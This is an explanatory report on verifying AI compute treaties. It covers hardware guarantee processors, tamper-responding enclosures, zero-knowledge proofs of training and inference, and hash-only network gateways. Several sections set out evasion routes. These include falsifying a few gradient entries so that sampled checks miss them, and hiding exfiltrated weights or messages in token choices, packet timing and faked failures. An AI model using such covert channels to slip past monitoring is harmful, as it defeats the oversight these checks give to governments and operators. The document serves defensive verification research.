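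Another option is to build the guarantee processor into the memory. AI chips keep weights and gradients in stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the main chip. A processor there could take weight snapshots directly and re-check samples of the arithmetic. It would also fit many kinds of AI chip, because all the leading ones need this memory and it is difficult to make. Petrie and Aarne report that major memory makers, including Samsung, are already trying to add processors to their products to make them faster. Samsung is a South Korean company, which might make it more acceptable to China than Nvidia, though South Korea is an ally of the United States. This option would take longer than using a network card, because it requires new memory chips, while a network card can be swapped in an existing server.

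Ansari points out that no published work has yet established how much a guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic. The estimates in the table cover only encryption. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an overhead of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary use, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support at the highest level.

### Enclosures that show or respond to tampering

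An open design is of little use if the prover can disconnect the guarantee processor without being detected. Petrie and Aarne describe two kinds of enclosure to prevent this.

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. It can be as simple as seals and cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. A *tamper-responding* enclosure contains sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires in its walls. As soon as they detect a break, the enclosure can erase the signing key, so that the chip can no longer produce valid statements, or destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses inside it. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the power is off.

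The choice depends on what the treaty is for. If the parties only want to know whether someone has broken the rules, the enclosure only needs to show tampering. If the chips must enforce the rules against a government that no longer cares about being caught, the enclosure has to disable them before anyone can remove the guarantee processor. Ansari argues that treaties should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. This fits the assumption that the prover wants to avoid exposure. It is also more realistic, since Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today. They can't estimate the cost per device, which matters a lot if the prover has to open thousands of them without leaving a trace.

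Ordinary maintenance may be a bigger obstacle than spies. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant through without letting tools in. Chips and cables also fail. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and if a tenth of them had required a technician to open an enclosure, there would have been about six openings a week. Each opening would be an opportunity to tamper, so inspectors would have to watch it or check the result. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that a cluster can tolerate some failures. An enclosure that destroys its chips when it detects tampering would also have to be very reliable, because a false alarm would ruin working hardware.

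### Rules that several parties must sign

AI methods change quickly, so the rules in the guarantee processors would need updates. A FlexHEG device would accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it, whereas an ordinary device needs only its manufacturer's signature. If five states held keys and four had to sign, no single state could change the rules or block a change.

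Petrie and Aarne would also allow the number of required signatures to vary with the type of change. A small adjustment to a limit might need three signatures, and a new version of the whole system might need four. An update could also change the list of signatories.

If the agreement is only between the United States and China, both would have to sign every update, so either could veto one, even if it fixed a serious security flaw. The design becomes more dangerous still if chips stop working without regular updates. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a guarantee processor that would block the chip if it went three months without an update. Either government could then shut down the other's AI industry by withholding its signature.

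One remedy is to have chips fall back on a basic set of rules if their updates run out. The chips would perhaps run more slowly under these rules, but nobody could revoke them. However, nobody could fix a flaw in the rules without the user's consent. A safer option is to use the guarantee processors only for verification. They would sign true statements about the work but never block it, and governments would decide how to respond to violations. Petrie and colleagues think such a system would give states no new power to coerce each other. It is hard to imagine China accepting anything else after the dispute over the H20.

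David Dalrymple, who came up with FlexHEG, originally wanted chips that would enforce agreed rules automatically and report nothing to anyone. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least at first. Many rules can't be checked on a chip, because the same computation can find a security flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. They also conclude that early versions would need physical inspections, and therefore a register of where the chips are.

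### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That target now looks unachievable. The prototype they mention measures only a chip's power consumption, and in April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, among the mechanisms that need further research.

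Their more detailed estimates depend on how easily the parts can be added to existing hardware. The last column shows what each estimate would mean if serious work began in January 2027.

| Route | Estimated time | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update or added parts, if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) | 2–4 years | 2029–2031 |
| Built into new AI chips (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7–7.9 years | late 2030 to late 2034 |
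| On-chip mechanisms in general (an estimate that Ansari cites) | 5.5–8 years | mid-2032 to early 2035 |

The second estimate allows one to four years to change the chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier development. The third allows 18 months to four years for development, followed by the four-year roll-out mentioned earlier. The two sources therefore largely agree that building the mechanism into new chips would take until the 2030s.

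AI systems could speed up the design work and the software, which make up much of the roughly 50 to 90 person-years in Petrie and Aarne's plan. They would do less to speed up manufacturing and installing millions of chips. Even after that, old chips would still pose a risk when they were no longer competitive. Rahman's simulated evader used A100s, a generation older than Meta's chips. A treaty that had to start within the next few years would need something that could be added to existing data centres, and of the options here, only seals, enclaves and perhaps modified network cards come close to meeting that need.

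### Whether two rivals can trust the same chip

Publishing the design of a guarantee processor doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Someone could add a hidden circuit that leaks keys or approves false records on command. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the main risk of such circuits in the early stages of design and manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and concludes that no single one is sufficient. It recommends combining several layers of protection, checking the most important chips most strictly, and having neutral organisations do the checks. Chipmakers are secretive, so these organisations would also need ways to share factory data without exposing trade secrets.

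A guarantee processor is a good candidate for the strictest checks because it is small. One possible check is to take finished chips at random and compare them with the published design under a microscope, which usually destroys them. Suppose a country has a million guarantee processors, and someone has replaced those on 16,384 AI chips, enough for a run like Meta's. About 1.6% of the processors would be false, so examining about 180 would give a 95% chance of including at least one. The examiners would still have to recognise the alteration. A change to the factory's template would be in every chip, so the number examined would hardly matter, and detection would depend on the quality of the examination.

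Petrie and Aarne propose two further measures. The guarantee processor could run on a programmable chip, which has a regular structure that is easier to inspect. The user lays out the chip's circuits only after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory would not know where the important functions would be. Alternatively, processors from different makers could run the same program side by side and compare their results. For example, an American and a Chinese processor could be paired so that a statement is valid only if both sign it.

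Pairing would protect the verifier better than the prover. Both processors would have to be corrupt to produce a false statement, so the verifier could rely on its own. But both would have access to the prover's data, and one corrupt processor would be enough to leak it. Either side could also disrupt the other's work by making its own processor disagree. To prevent leaks, the prover would have to control everything that leaves the enclosure, including what the verifier's processor sends. If it can do that reliably, the two sides may not need a chip that they both trust, and some designs try to do without one by monitoring only the cables.

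## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A prover that can control everything leaving its site could send out only a mathematical proof. For a training run, a zero-knowledge proof would establish that the committed weights result from the committed procedure on the committed data. The verifier would hold a few hashes and the proof, which it would check on its own computer.

Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has practically no chance of passing with a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the verifier can't work out any hidden value from the proof.

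A zero-knowledge proof fails if the statement it is meant to prove is false. This property, called soundness, removes the need for a trusted chip or a trusted inspector. The prover can compute the proof on any chip, with any software, in a building that no foreigner has entered, so the United States and China could each accept proofs computed on the other's chips. By contrast, a report from a secure enclave is worthless once someone has stolen the signing key, and a re-run needs a place where both sides will allow the secret files to be loaded. The main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computation they take.

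### Turning arithmetic into constraints

A proof system first turns the computation into *constraints*, which are equations that hold only if every step is correct. To prove that y = (a + b) × c, the prover writes down an intermediate value s and shows that s = a + b and y = s × c.

The equations use a finite field, a limited set of whole numbers in which results wrap round when they get too large. In the field of the numbers 0 to 100, 60 + 70 gives 29, because 130 − 101 = 29. Dividing by 7 is the same as multiplying by 29, because 7 × 29 = 203, which wraps round to 1. Results are always whole numbers, so they never need rounding. The proof works roughly as follows.

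1. The prover makes a table of all the intermediate values, turns the table into polynomials (curves that pass through the values) and commits to them with hashes.
2. If all the constraints hold, certain combinations of these polynomials are identical. If even one constraint fails, they differ. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so a point picked at random from 2¹²⁸ numbers will almost certainly expose the difference.
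3. The prover opens the polynomials at a few random points. It takes these points from a hash of its own commitments, so it can't choose convenient ones and the verifier doesn't need to be present.
4. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials hide the table. For example, the prover can hide the secret 42 in the line 42 + 17x, where 17 is random. A verifier that learns only that the line passes through 93 at x = 3 can't tell what the secret is, because for every possible secret there is a slope that fits.

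Neural networks take a lot of computation to express in this way. A common operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, but a finite field has no negative numbers. In the example above, 100 represents −1. The prover therefore has to split each number into bits, or look it up in a table, to show which numbers count as negative. Rounding needs similar extra constraints, while a chip does it in hardware with almost no extra work. The prover also has to encode and hash the whole table of intermediate values, most of which an ordinary chip discards within moments.

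Most systems avoid some of this work by converting the model to whole numbers, so that 1.234 might become 1,234 thousandths. Freivalds' algorithm can then check matrix multiplication very quickly. To check that C = A × B, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This means multiplying a matrix by a list three times instead of multiplying two matrices together. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, that is over 5,000 times less arithmetic.

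But the whole-number model differs slightly from the model that the developer trained. Training uses floating-point numbers, and rounding makes their sums depend on the order of addition. Because A(Br) and Cr are summed in different orders, the quick check would reject honest results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider converting to whole numbers acceptable for inference but not for training, where the proof has to match the weights that the chips produced. Chips can already multiply 8-bit whole numbers exactly, which would make the quick check usable, but the researchers know of no frontier model trained entirely that way.

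### What researchers have proved so far

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a special proof for ReLU and its gradient, and combined the proofs for different layers and training steps. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) folds the proof for each update into a single proof of the whole run so far. VeriLoRA (2026) covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

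| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training of an 8-layer network, 64 examples per batch | 10 million | under 1 second |
| Kaizen | Training of an image classifier, 16 pictures per batch | 10 million | 15–22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning of a language model | 13 billion, mostly frozen | about 250 seconds |

Kaizen's proof is 1.36 MB regardless of how many updates it covers, and takes about a tenth of a second to check. But the prover's work grows with every update, as *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) notes of existing methods. Proving one update takes 15 minutes for a model with 1/40,000 as many weights as Meta's. Even at that rate, the 1.15 million updates in Meta's run would take 33 years to prove.

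Baker and colleagues estimate that a zero-knowledge proof of training would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving the 78-day training run of Llama 3.1 405B on the same chips would take more than 100,000 years. They also expect that the developer would have to reveal the model's architecture.

One way to reduce the computation is to prove a property of the finished model instead of proving its training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. In their scheme, the two sides agree on a test, such as a measure of how often the model refuses harmful requests. The prover commits to the weights before the verifier chooses the test texts, and then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations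 took 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

A proof of a model's test score could support a rule about which capabilities a model may have. It wouldn't support a compute limit, because the score doesn't show how much training the model had. It also works poorly for secret tests, because the prover has to see the test texts to produce the proof. The architecture is public in this scheme as well.

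### Proving random samples of a run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a different design in June 2026. It would prove the floating-point operations the chips actually performed, but only at random places in the run. Nobody has built it. The overheads below are estimates, except for that of deterministic training, which they measured on a small model.

1. **Commitments before training.** The prover publishes h = H(H(S) ∥ R(D) ∥ R(W₀)). Here S is a complete description of one training update, D is the dataset, W₀ the starting weights, H a hash function and R a Merkle root, and ∥ means joining. S stays secret. The prover can add a hash of its promises, such as a maximum number of operations.
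2. **Fingerprints during training.** At every update, the chips compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in each layer. In Meta's model, with 126 layers, that makes 756 roots per update. The prover publishes them in a chain in which each link depends on the one before, so it can't replace an earlier link later.
3. **A network record.** Devices on the cables between servers hash the traffic independently of the prover.
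4. **A proof of the first step.** The verifier picks random texts from the committed dataset. The prover performs one update on them, starting from W₀, and proves that it followed S.
5. **Proofs of sampled steps.** Before training, the verifier commits to a secret random number. Once the chain of fingerprints is closed, the verifier reveals the number, which determines which updates, layers and entries the prover has to prove.
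6. **A running total.** Each proof carries a count of operations so far, F(t) = F(t − 1) + f, where f is the number in one update, and shows that F(t) is below the promised maximum.

With batches of 16 million tokens, one update in Meta's run took about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. At that rate, a run would reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations after about 25,700 updates.

The network record reintroduces a device that somebody has to trust. The record is needed because a proof can verify a computation without showing which machine performed it. A prover could supply valid proofs for a permitted run on one cluster while the declared cluster trained something else. The record ties the proofs to traffic that passed between the declared servers.

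### Checking one number at a time

To answer a challenge, the prover loads the weights from just before the sampled update and repeats the update on its own chips. It gives the results to a zkVM, a program that runs another program and produces a proof that the other program ran correctly. The inner program is public and the same for every model. Without repeating the update, it checks that the numbers it receives match the published roots and follow from one another.

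Suppose the challenge is about one entry in the result of a matrix multiplication. In Meta's model that entry may be the sum of 16,384 products.

- The program checks, through Merkle trees, that the inputs, the weights and the entry are all among the values to which the prover committed.
- It repeats the 16,384 multiplications and additions in the chip's own order, with the chip's own rounding. To do this in a finite field, it splits every number into its sign, exponent and digits. Each multiplication and addition together take about 90 constraints.
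- If the entry then goes through a function such as ReLU, the program looks up the answer. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a complete table is small.

That comes to about 1.5 million constraints for one entry. The paper assumes that a chip can prove a million constraints per second, so an entry takes about 1.5 seconds. Proving every entry this way is impractical. For a batch of only 2,048 tokens, the matrix sizes imply about 2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, which would take 1,024 chips seven years to prove. The same chips could train on that batch in about a hundredth of a second.

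The verifier therefore samples 4,605 entries from each multiplication. If at least 1% of the entries are false, it misses all of them with a probability of 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The paper estimates these costs on 1,024 chips:

| What the prover has to prove | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forwards or backwards | 11 minutes | $360 |
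| A whole update | 7 hours | $14,000 |

The zkVM can merge all these proofs into a single proof of about 200 KB, which a laptop can check in milliseconds. The prover's overhead during training would be about 2–10%, or up to eight more days for Meta's run. Most of this would come from making the training deterministic. Computing the fingerprints would add 0.5–1.5%.

### Gaps in the cost estimate

The seven hours are for a batch of 2,048 tokens, but Meta's batches held 16 million. Most of the proof wouldn't grow with the batch, because the verifier would sample the same number of entries. The exception is the part that checks the gradients of weight matrices, where each entry is a sum over every token in the batch. With 16 million tokens, the proof of one update would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ constraints, over 200 times as many as for 2,048 tokens, and take about 68 days on 1,024 chips. The verifier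 could instead sample the share of the batch that one group of servers processed. That would bring the proving time back down, but the proof would then cover only a small part of the update.

Storage is also a tighter constraint than it seems. In the paper, the prover keeps the weights from the last 100 updates, which take up 81 TB. At about six seconds per update, that covers less than ten minutes of Meta's run. To repeat an update in full, the prover also needs the optimiser's running averages, which would raise the total to about 400 TB. To let the verifier choose from the whole run after it ends, the prover would have to either keep every set of weights, which would take about 930 PB (nearly four times Meta's storage), or recreate them from occasional snapshots. The alternative is to draw a sample every ten minutes and delete the rest, much as in *SciCheck*. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues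 describe this variant but have not yet fully analysed its security.

The paper's low cost estimate and its strong security guarantee are for different audits. A typical mix of challenges would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of an assumed $100 million training budget, but it includes only ten whole updates. If the prover falsified 1% of all updates, those ten would have about a 10% chance of including a falsified one. The other 10,600 challenges each test only one operation or a few layers. The paper's security analysis assumes 1,000 sampled updates, which would reduce the chance of missing every falsified update to 4 in 100,000. Proving all 1,000 as whole updates would cost $14 million.

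Compute limits need far fewer challenges, because cheating on them changes things that are easy to check.

- **A larger model.** A model with wider layers has weight matrices of a different shape, so the first check against the committed weights fails. One with more layers produces gradients that don't match the declared ones.
- **More data.** If the prover trains on α times as much data as it committed to, Q random checks of the inputs detect this with a probability of 1 − α^(−Q). Two checks give 99% for ten times the data, and seven for twice the data. An extra 10% takes 49.
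- **More updates.** The network record would show more exchanges between servers than the declared number of updates requires.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000–25,000. Their basic design doesn't prove that the starting weights are random. A prover could take a model already trained with 10²⁵ operations, commit to it as W₀, and start the count at zero. This is a version of the trick Shavit described, in which a prover splits one long run into several. The paper lists proof of the starting weights' origin as a later extension that still needs work. Deriving the weights from a public seed, as Choi and colleagues proposed, should solve most of the problem.

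### Changes too small for the sample

With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of detection falls quickly once fewer than one entry in a thousand is false.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1% | practically certain |
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 4.5% |

This hardly matters for a compute limit, since nobody can hide a forbidden amount of training in a few false entries, but it matters a lot for a claim about data or code, because a few entries can steer the whole update. For example, at each position in the training text, the model gives a probability to each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. At the step that compares these predictions with the text, the gradient consists of the probabilities, with 1 subtracted for the token that actually came next. A prover that wanted the model to learn a different next token would have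 to falsify only two of the 128,256 entries.

Even if it did this at every position in the batch, only 0.0016% of the entries would be false. If the verifier sampled this gradient like any other result, 4,605 samples would have about a 7% chance of including a false entry. Sampling ten updates would raise that to about 50%. Checks on later calculations would pass, because those calculations would follow correctly from the false entries. The program could prevent this by always testing the entry for the committed next token, but its designers would have to find every such weak point in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the smallest change that a rational cheat could exploit as an open question.

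Changes made at only a few points in training are just as hard to find. If 1,000 of 1.15 million updates are sampled, a single false update has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked.

Chips also occasionally make undetected calculation errors, and the paper cites rates of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At 27 chip-hours per update, 1,000 sampled updates from Meta's run would include between zero and three with such an error. The prover couldn't prove these updates, because a correct re-run wouldn't match the published fingerprints. The verifier would again have to determine whether a failed proof came from a malfunction or a forgery.

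### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Kaizen and zkDL both demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation, the backward pass that computes the gradients, for models with ten million weights. This is the paper's riskiest step, and the paper says that nobody has ever demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million weights or more. That claim is puzzling because the paper itself also describes VeriLoRA's proof of backward passes in a model with 13 billion.

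The detailed version of the remark covers only proofs for a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in which the gradients match the chip's floating-point results bit for bit. Kaizen, zkDL and VeriLoRA all used whole-number arithmetic, and Kaizen and zkDL also used other types of network. The short version is therefore wrong, but the detailed version is consistent with these results.

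Backpropagation uses mostly the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass, and three systems have shown that a proof can cover it. Reproducing a chip's rounding exactly in both the forward and backward passes, with a reasonable amount of computation, remains untested. This looks more like a hard engineering problem than a fundamental obstacle, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that failure would force them to redesign the protocol.

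### What the design leaves out

The first version covers only dense pre-training, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. This fits Llama 3.1 405B, but many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which the data determine which weights process each token. For these models, the prover would also have to commit to each choice and prove it.

The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning either. The prover would have to show that the model's attempts came from the committed weights and random seeds, and that the rewards were correct. The paper suggests starting with tasks that a simple rule can score, such as mathematics and programming. If another model gives the rewards, that model's training must be verified too. Without these two extensions, the design can't verify the training of a typical leading model from start to finish.

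It also can't observe traffic between chips inside one server, so much of the communication would leave no independent record. Training across several data centres is also left for later.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 if work began when the paper appeared. They list thirteen open problems. The most urgent are the proof of backpropagation, a faster deterministic attention kernel, and a standard way to match the bytes on a cable with the numbers in the model. Three years seems optimistic for solving them all, but they argue that special verification chips would take six to ten years.

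### FlashProve and the cost of proving inference

Proofs of inference have advanced much further. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which proves that a particular committed model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's researchers built it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

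Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

| FlashProve on one H100 with 24 processor cores | |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds, or 21 on a single processor thread |
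| Chip time compared with ordinary serving | 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load tested |

A factor of 72 to 94 is thousands of times lower than the 5 × 10⁵ that Baker and colleagues gave for training. The two figures are for different tasks, but the gap suggests that the older estimate is a poor guide to what proof systems can now do. FlashProve also shows that a proof can cover a mixture-of-experts model, at least in the forward pass.

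FlashProve is limited to requests of 1,024 tokens, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), and the tests used weights rounded to 4 bits. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a proof-checking language, and also used Lean to write a slow reference verifier. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

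Anthropic lists checking compliance with AI pacing rules among the uses of these proofs, since a regulator could confirm that hardware is serving a model. A verifier could ask for proofs of one reply in 10,000, chosen at random, which would add less than 1% to the chip time. This would support the claim that a cluster served approved models, but it wouldn't show that the cluster did nothing else.

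FlashProve doesn't prove training. Its commitment covers one fixed set of weights, but training changes the weights at every update. Making a new commitment after each update might be manageable. At 39 minutes each on one H100, commitments for Meta's 1.15 million updates would take about 750,000 chip-hours, or 2.4% of the run. But FlashProve also doesn't cover the backward pass, the optimiser or the more precise arithmetic of training. If someone could add these with the same relative overhead, proving one update in a thousand would take 7–9% of the training's chip time. The proof would cover every number in the chosen updates, so it would catch even small changes to a gradient there. This may be better than sampling individual entries, but nobody has yet shown that the overhead would stay that low.

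### New attacks on cryptography

The proofs are secure only if the cryptography they use is secure, and AI systems found new weaknesses in cryptography in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which underlie some newer encryption methods (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, December 2026). FlashProve and the June design build their proofs from hash functions rather than lattices, so this attack doesn't affect them.

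Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to other findings, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). US officials responded by urging a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which replaces today's public-key encryption and signatures but keeps standard hash functions such as SHA-256. This suggests that the weakness is not in the hash functions, but outsiders can't confirm that.

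The June design uses SHA-256 for the network record and a newer hash called Poseidon for the model's fingerprints, because Poseidon needs about a hundredth as many constraints. Cryptographers have studied Poseidon for much less time than SHA-256. The designers could replace it with a similar hash before a run starts, but if someone broke it during a run, the prover might be able to alter records it had already committed to. The design also relies on the verifier's digital signature, which should be post-quantum, to close the chain of fingerprints.

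### What the verifier still learns

The proofs hide the weights, data and intermediate results. The design also keeps the architecture private, which Baker and colleagues had thought impossible. Like other regular commitments, the published fingerprints still reveal the number of layers and the timing of the run. The paper's formal version also makes the number of updates and the training schedule public.

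The running total of operations may reveal the most. If each proof shows it, a rival can subtract one total from the next to get the operations in a single update. For Meta's run, that is 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, and dividing by six gives 6.5 × 10¹⁸, the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in a batch. A rival that guessed a batch of 16 million tokens would calculate about 405 billion weights. The prover could avoid this by keeping the total secret and proving only that it is below the limit, but the verifier would still learn the model's approximate scale from the run's storage and network traffic.

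## Network taps that pass on only hashes

The zero-knowledge design relies on network taps to tie its proofs to particular machines. The prover will suspect a tap of spying because it reads the prover's traffic, and the verifier will suspect tampering because the tap sits in the prover's building. Cankaya and colleagues presented a Secure Gateway Device to get around both problems at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The device would tap every link between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier would receive only hashes of the traffic, the prover would keep the content, and the two sides wouldn't need a chip that both trust.

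The gateway is meant to stop results from leaving the data centre unrecorded. It doesn't prevent secret work inside, but a secretly trained model is of little use if neither the model nor its answers can get out.

### One packet's way through the gateway

Networks carry data in packets. Each packet has content and a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information. Suppose a chip in the data centre has just produced part of a chatbot's reply.

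1. **Arrival.** The packet reaches the gateway before the operator encrypts it for the internet, so its content is still readable. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted content and the prover keeps the keys.
2. **New header values.** A sender can choose some header fields freely and could hide a message in them. For example, a computer that opens a connection typically picks one of 28,232 port numbers, which is enough to hide almost 15 bits. The gateway overwrites such fields with random values and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table of the old and new values so that answers still reach the right program.
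3. **Regular timing.** The gateway holds packets for perhaps 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message. It also sends them out with its own transmitter, which removes any signal hidden in the light itself.
4. **Hashing.** A processor joins the contents of an agreed number of packets and hashes them. It leaves out the headers, which operators rarely keep.
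5. **Delivery.** The packet continues to the user, the hash goes to the verifier over a separate fibre, and the prover stores the content.

Incoming traffic is handled the same way. Users should hardly notice the delay, because a language model already takes around 30 milliseconds to produce each token.

### Optical splitters instead of a trusted chip

The hash processor that the verifier relies on reads the prover's unencrypted traffic, so the prover needs to know that the processor outputs only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues provide this assurance with optical splitters. In the simplest kind, two glass fibres are fused so that some of the light in one crosses into the other, copying the signal. A splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it far more easily than a chip. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents whoever receives the copy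 from interfering with the original signal.

A splitter on the hash processor's output gives the prover a copy of everything it sends. The prover recomputes the hashes from the stored content and checks that they match the copy. The processor could still hide information in the timing or brightness of its signal, so the hashes pass through a re-timer, controlled by the prover, that retransmits them at regular intervals. The prover could use the re-timer to alter the hashes, so a second splitter sends a copy of the re-timer's output back to the verifier's processor for comparison.

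| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | The prover recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timer for the hashes | Prover | The verifier's processor compares its input and output |
| Random number devices | Each side relies on its own | Both watch which values appear in the headers |
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Both inspect them, if necessary in a laboratory |

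A corrupt chip can therefore cause a mismatch but can't easily cause an undetected leak or forgery. The two sides would still need a safe way to report mismatches, because an alarm also sends a signal out of the building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists the alarm channel as an open question.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

The gateway gets its new, random header values from a coin-flip protocol. If the prover chose the values, it could use them to send messages, and if the verifier chose them, a corrupt gateway could use them to leak secrets. Fixed values would carry no messages, but some of these fields have to be unpredictable because an attacker who can guess them may be able to hijack the connection.

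Suppose the two sides need four random bits.

1. The prover's device picks 1011 and the verifier's picks 0110. Each sends the other a commitment to its choice, with a long random number attached as for any short record.
2. After both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their strings and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the strings with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. The result is 1101.

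If either side picks its string at random, all 16 results are equally likely, whatever the other side picks. The commitments are essential because, without them, a prover that wanted the result 0001 could wait until it saw the other side's string, say 0110, and then answer 0111.

The side that reveals its string last learns the result first, and could refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. It would gain little, because the refusal would be obvious. The devices generate the numbers in bulk beforehand, so traffic doesn't have to wait for them, and the gateway uses them in order. Each side can then check through its own splitter that the right number appears in the right header.

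### What the record proves

The hashes commit the prover to everything that crossed the boundary. Months later, the verifier can pick a hash and demand the data that produced it. The prover would then load that data into a guarded facility.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet contains one token, and the data centre sends replies of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. Before the facility can check this hash, the prover must supply both prompts and the matching parts of both replies, so that the facility can regenerate the same 150 packets. Using more packets per hash leaves fewer hashes to store but requires more computation per check.

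The prover has to store a lot of data, but the hard drives would cost less than 1% of what the data centre costs. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of formatting around every token. A year of this traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes, and the drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million. Storing the text more efficiently could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude.

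The record doesn't show what happened inside the cluster. If re-runs confirm that the sampled replies came from declared models, the verifier knows that the chips did the declared work. It can rule out other work only if the declared work would have kept the chips busy. A cluster at 60% load has room for a secret job, and the gateway would record no sign of it until its results left the building. Some results might never need to leave. A secret model could do AI research in the same cluster, although its discoveries would eventually have to leave to be useful elsewhere.

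The gateway can't keep secret instructions out either, because users can type anything into a prompt. The design therefore depends on controlling what leaves.

### Information hidden in ordinary replies

A prover could hide secret results in the wording of legitimate replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a thief who has taken over a company's server could use this technique to send out its model's weights. The paper's defence, like DiFR, flags tokens that rounding differences can't plausibly explain. Where two tokens are almost tied, the thief can still send one bit by choosing between them.

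With this check, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity on a model with 30 billion weights. A token from that model's vocabulary can carry at most about 17 bits, so the thief could send roughly 0.1 bit per token. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that if the servers sent out a terabyte a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

A large cluster sends out far more. Cankaya and colleagues assume 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, for a total of 400 million tokens per second. At 0.1 bit per token, that allows 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip generates replies all the time and the prover controls all of them. But a prover could use a tenth of the replies and still finish within a month.

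They also estimated two other hidden channels. The table shows how long each would take to send out the 810 GB of weights in the running example.

| Where the prover hides information | Estimated capacity | Time for 810 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in replies | 40 megabits per second | 2 days |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window, on one 100-gigabit link | 1.9 kilobits per second | over 100 years |
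| Faked hardware failures | about 1 kilobit per day | over 10 million years |

The failure estimate applies the interruption rate from Meta's training run to 200,000 chips, which gives about 96 failures a day. If a failure can cut off a reply after any of 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can carry 13 bits of information.

The prover can potentially send much more information through the order of the packets than through their number, because it controls thousands of connections and can interleave their packets as it likes. The gateway can prevent most of this by sending a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, always in the same order. If the prover fakes failures to send a message, the verifier can look for suspicious failure rates, or the gateway can garble the message by adding fake failures of its own.

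Cankaya and colleagues propose two remedies for the choice of tokens:

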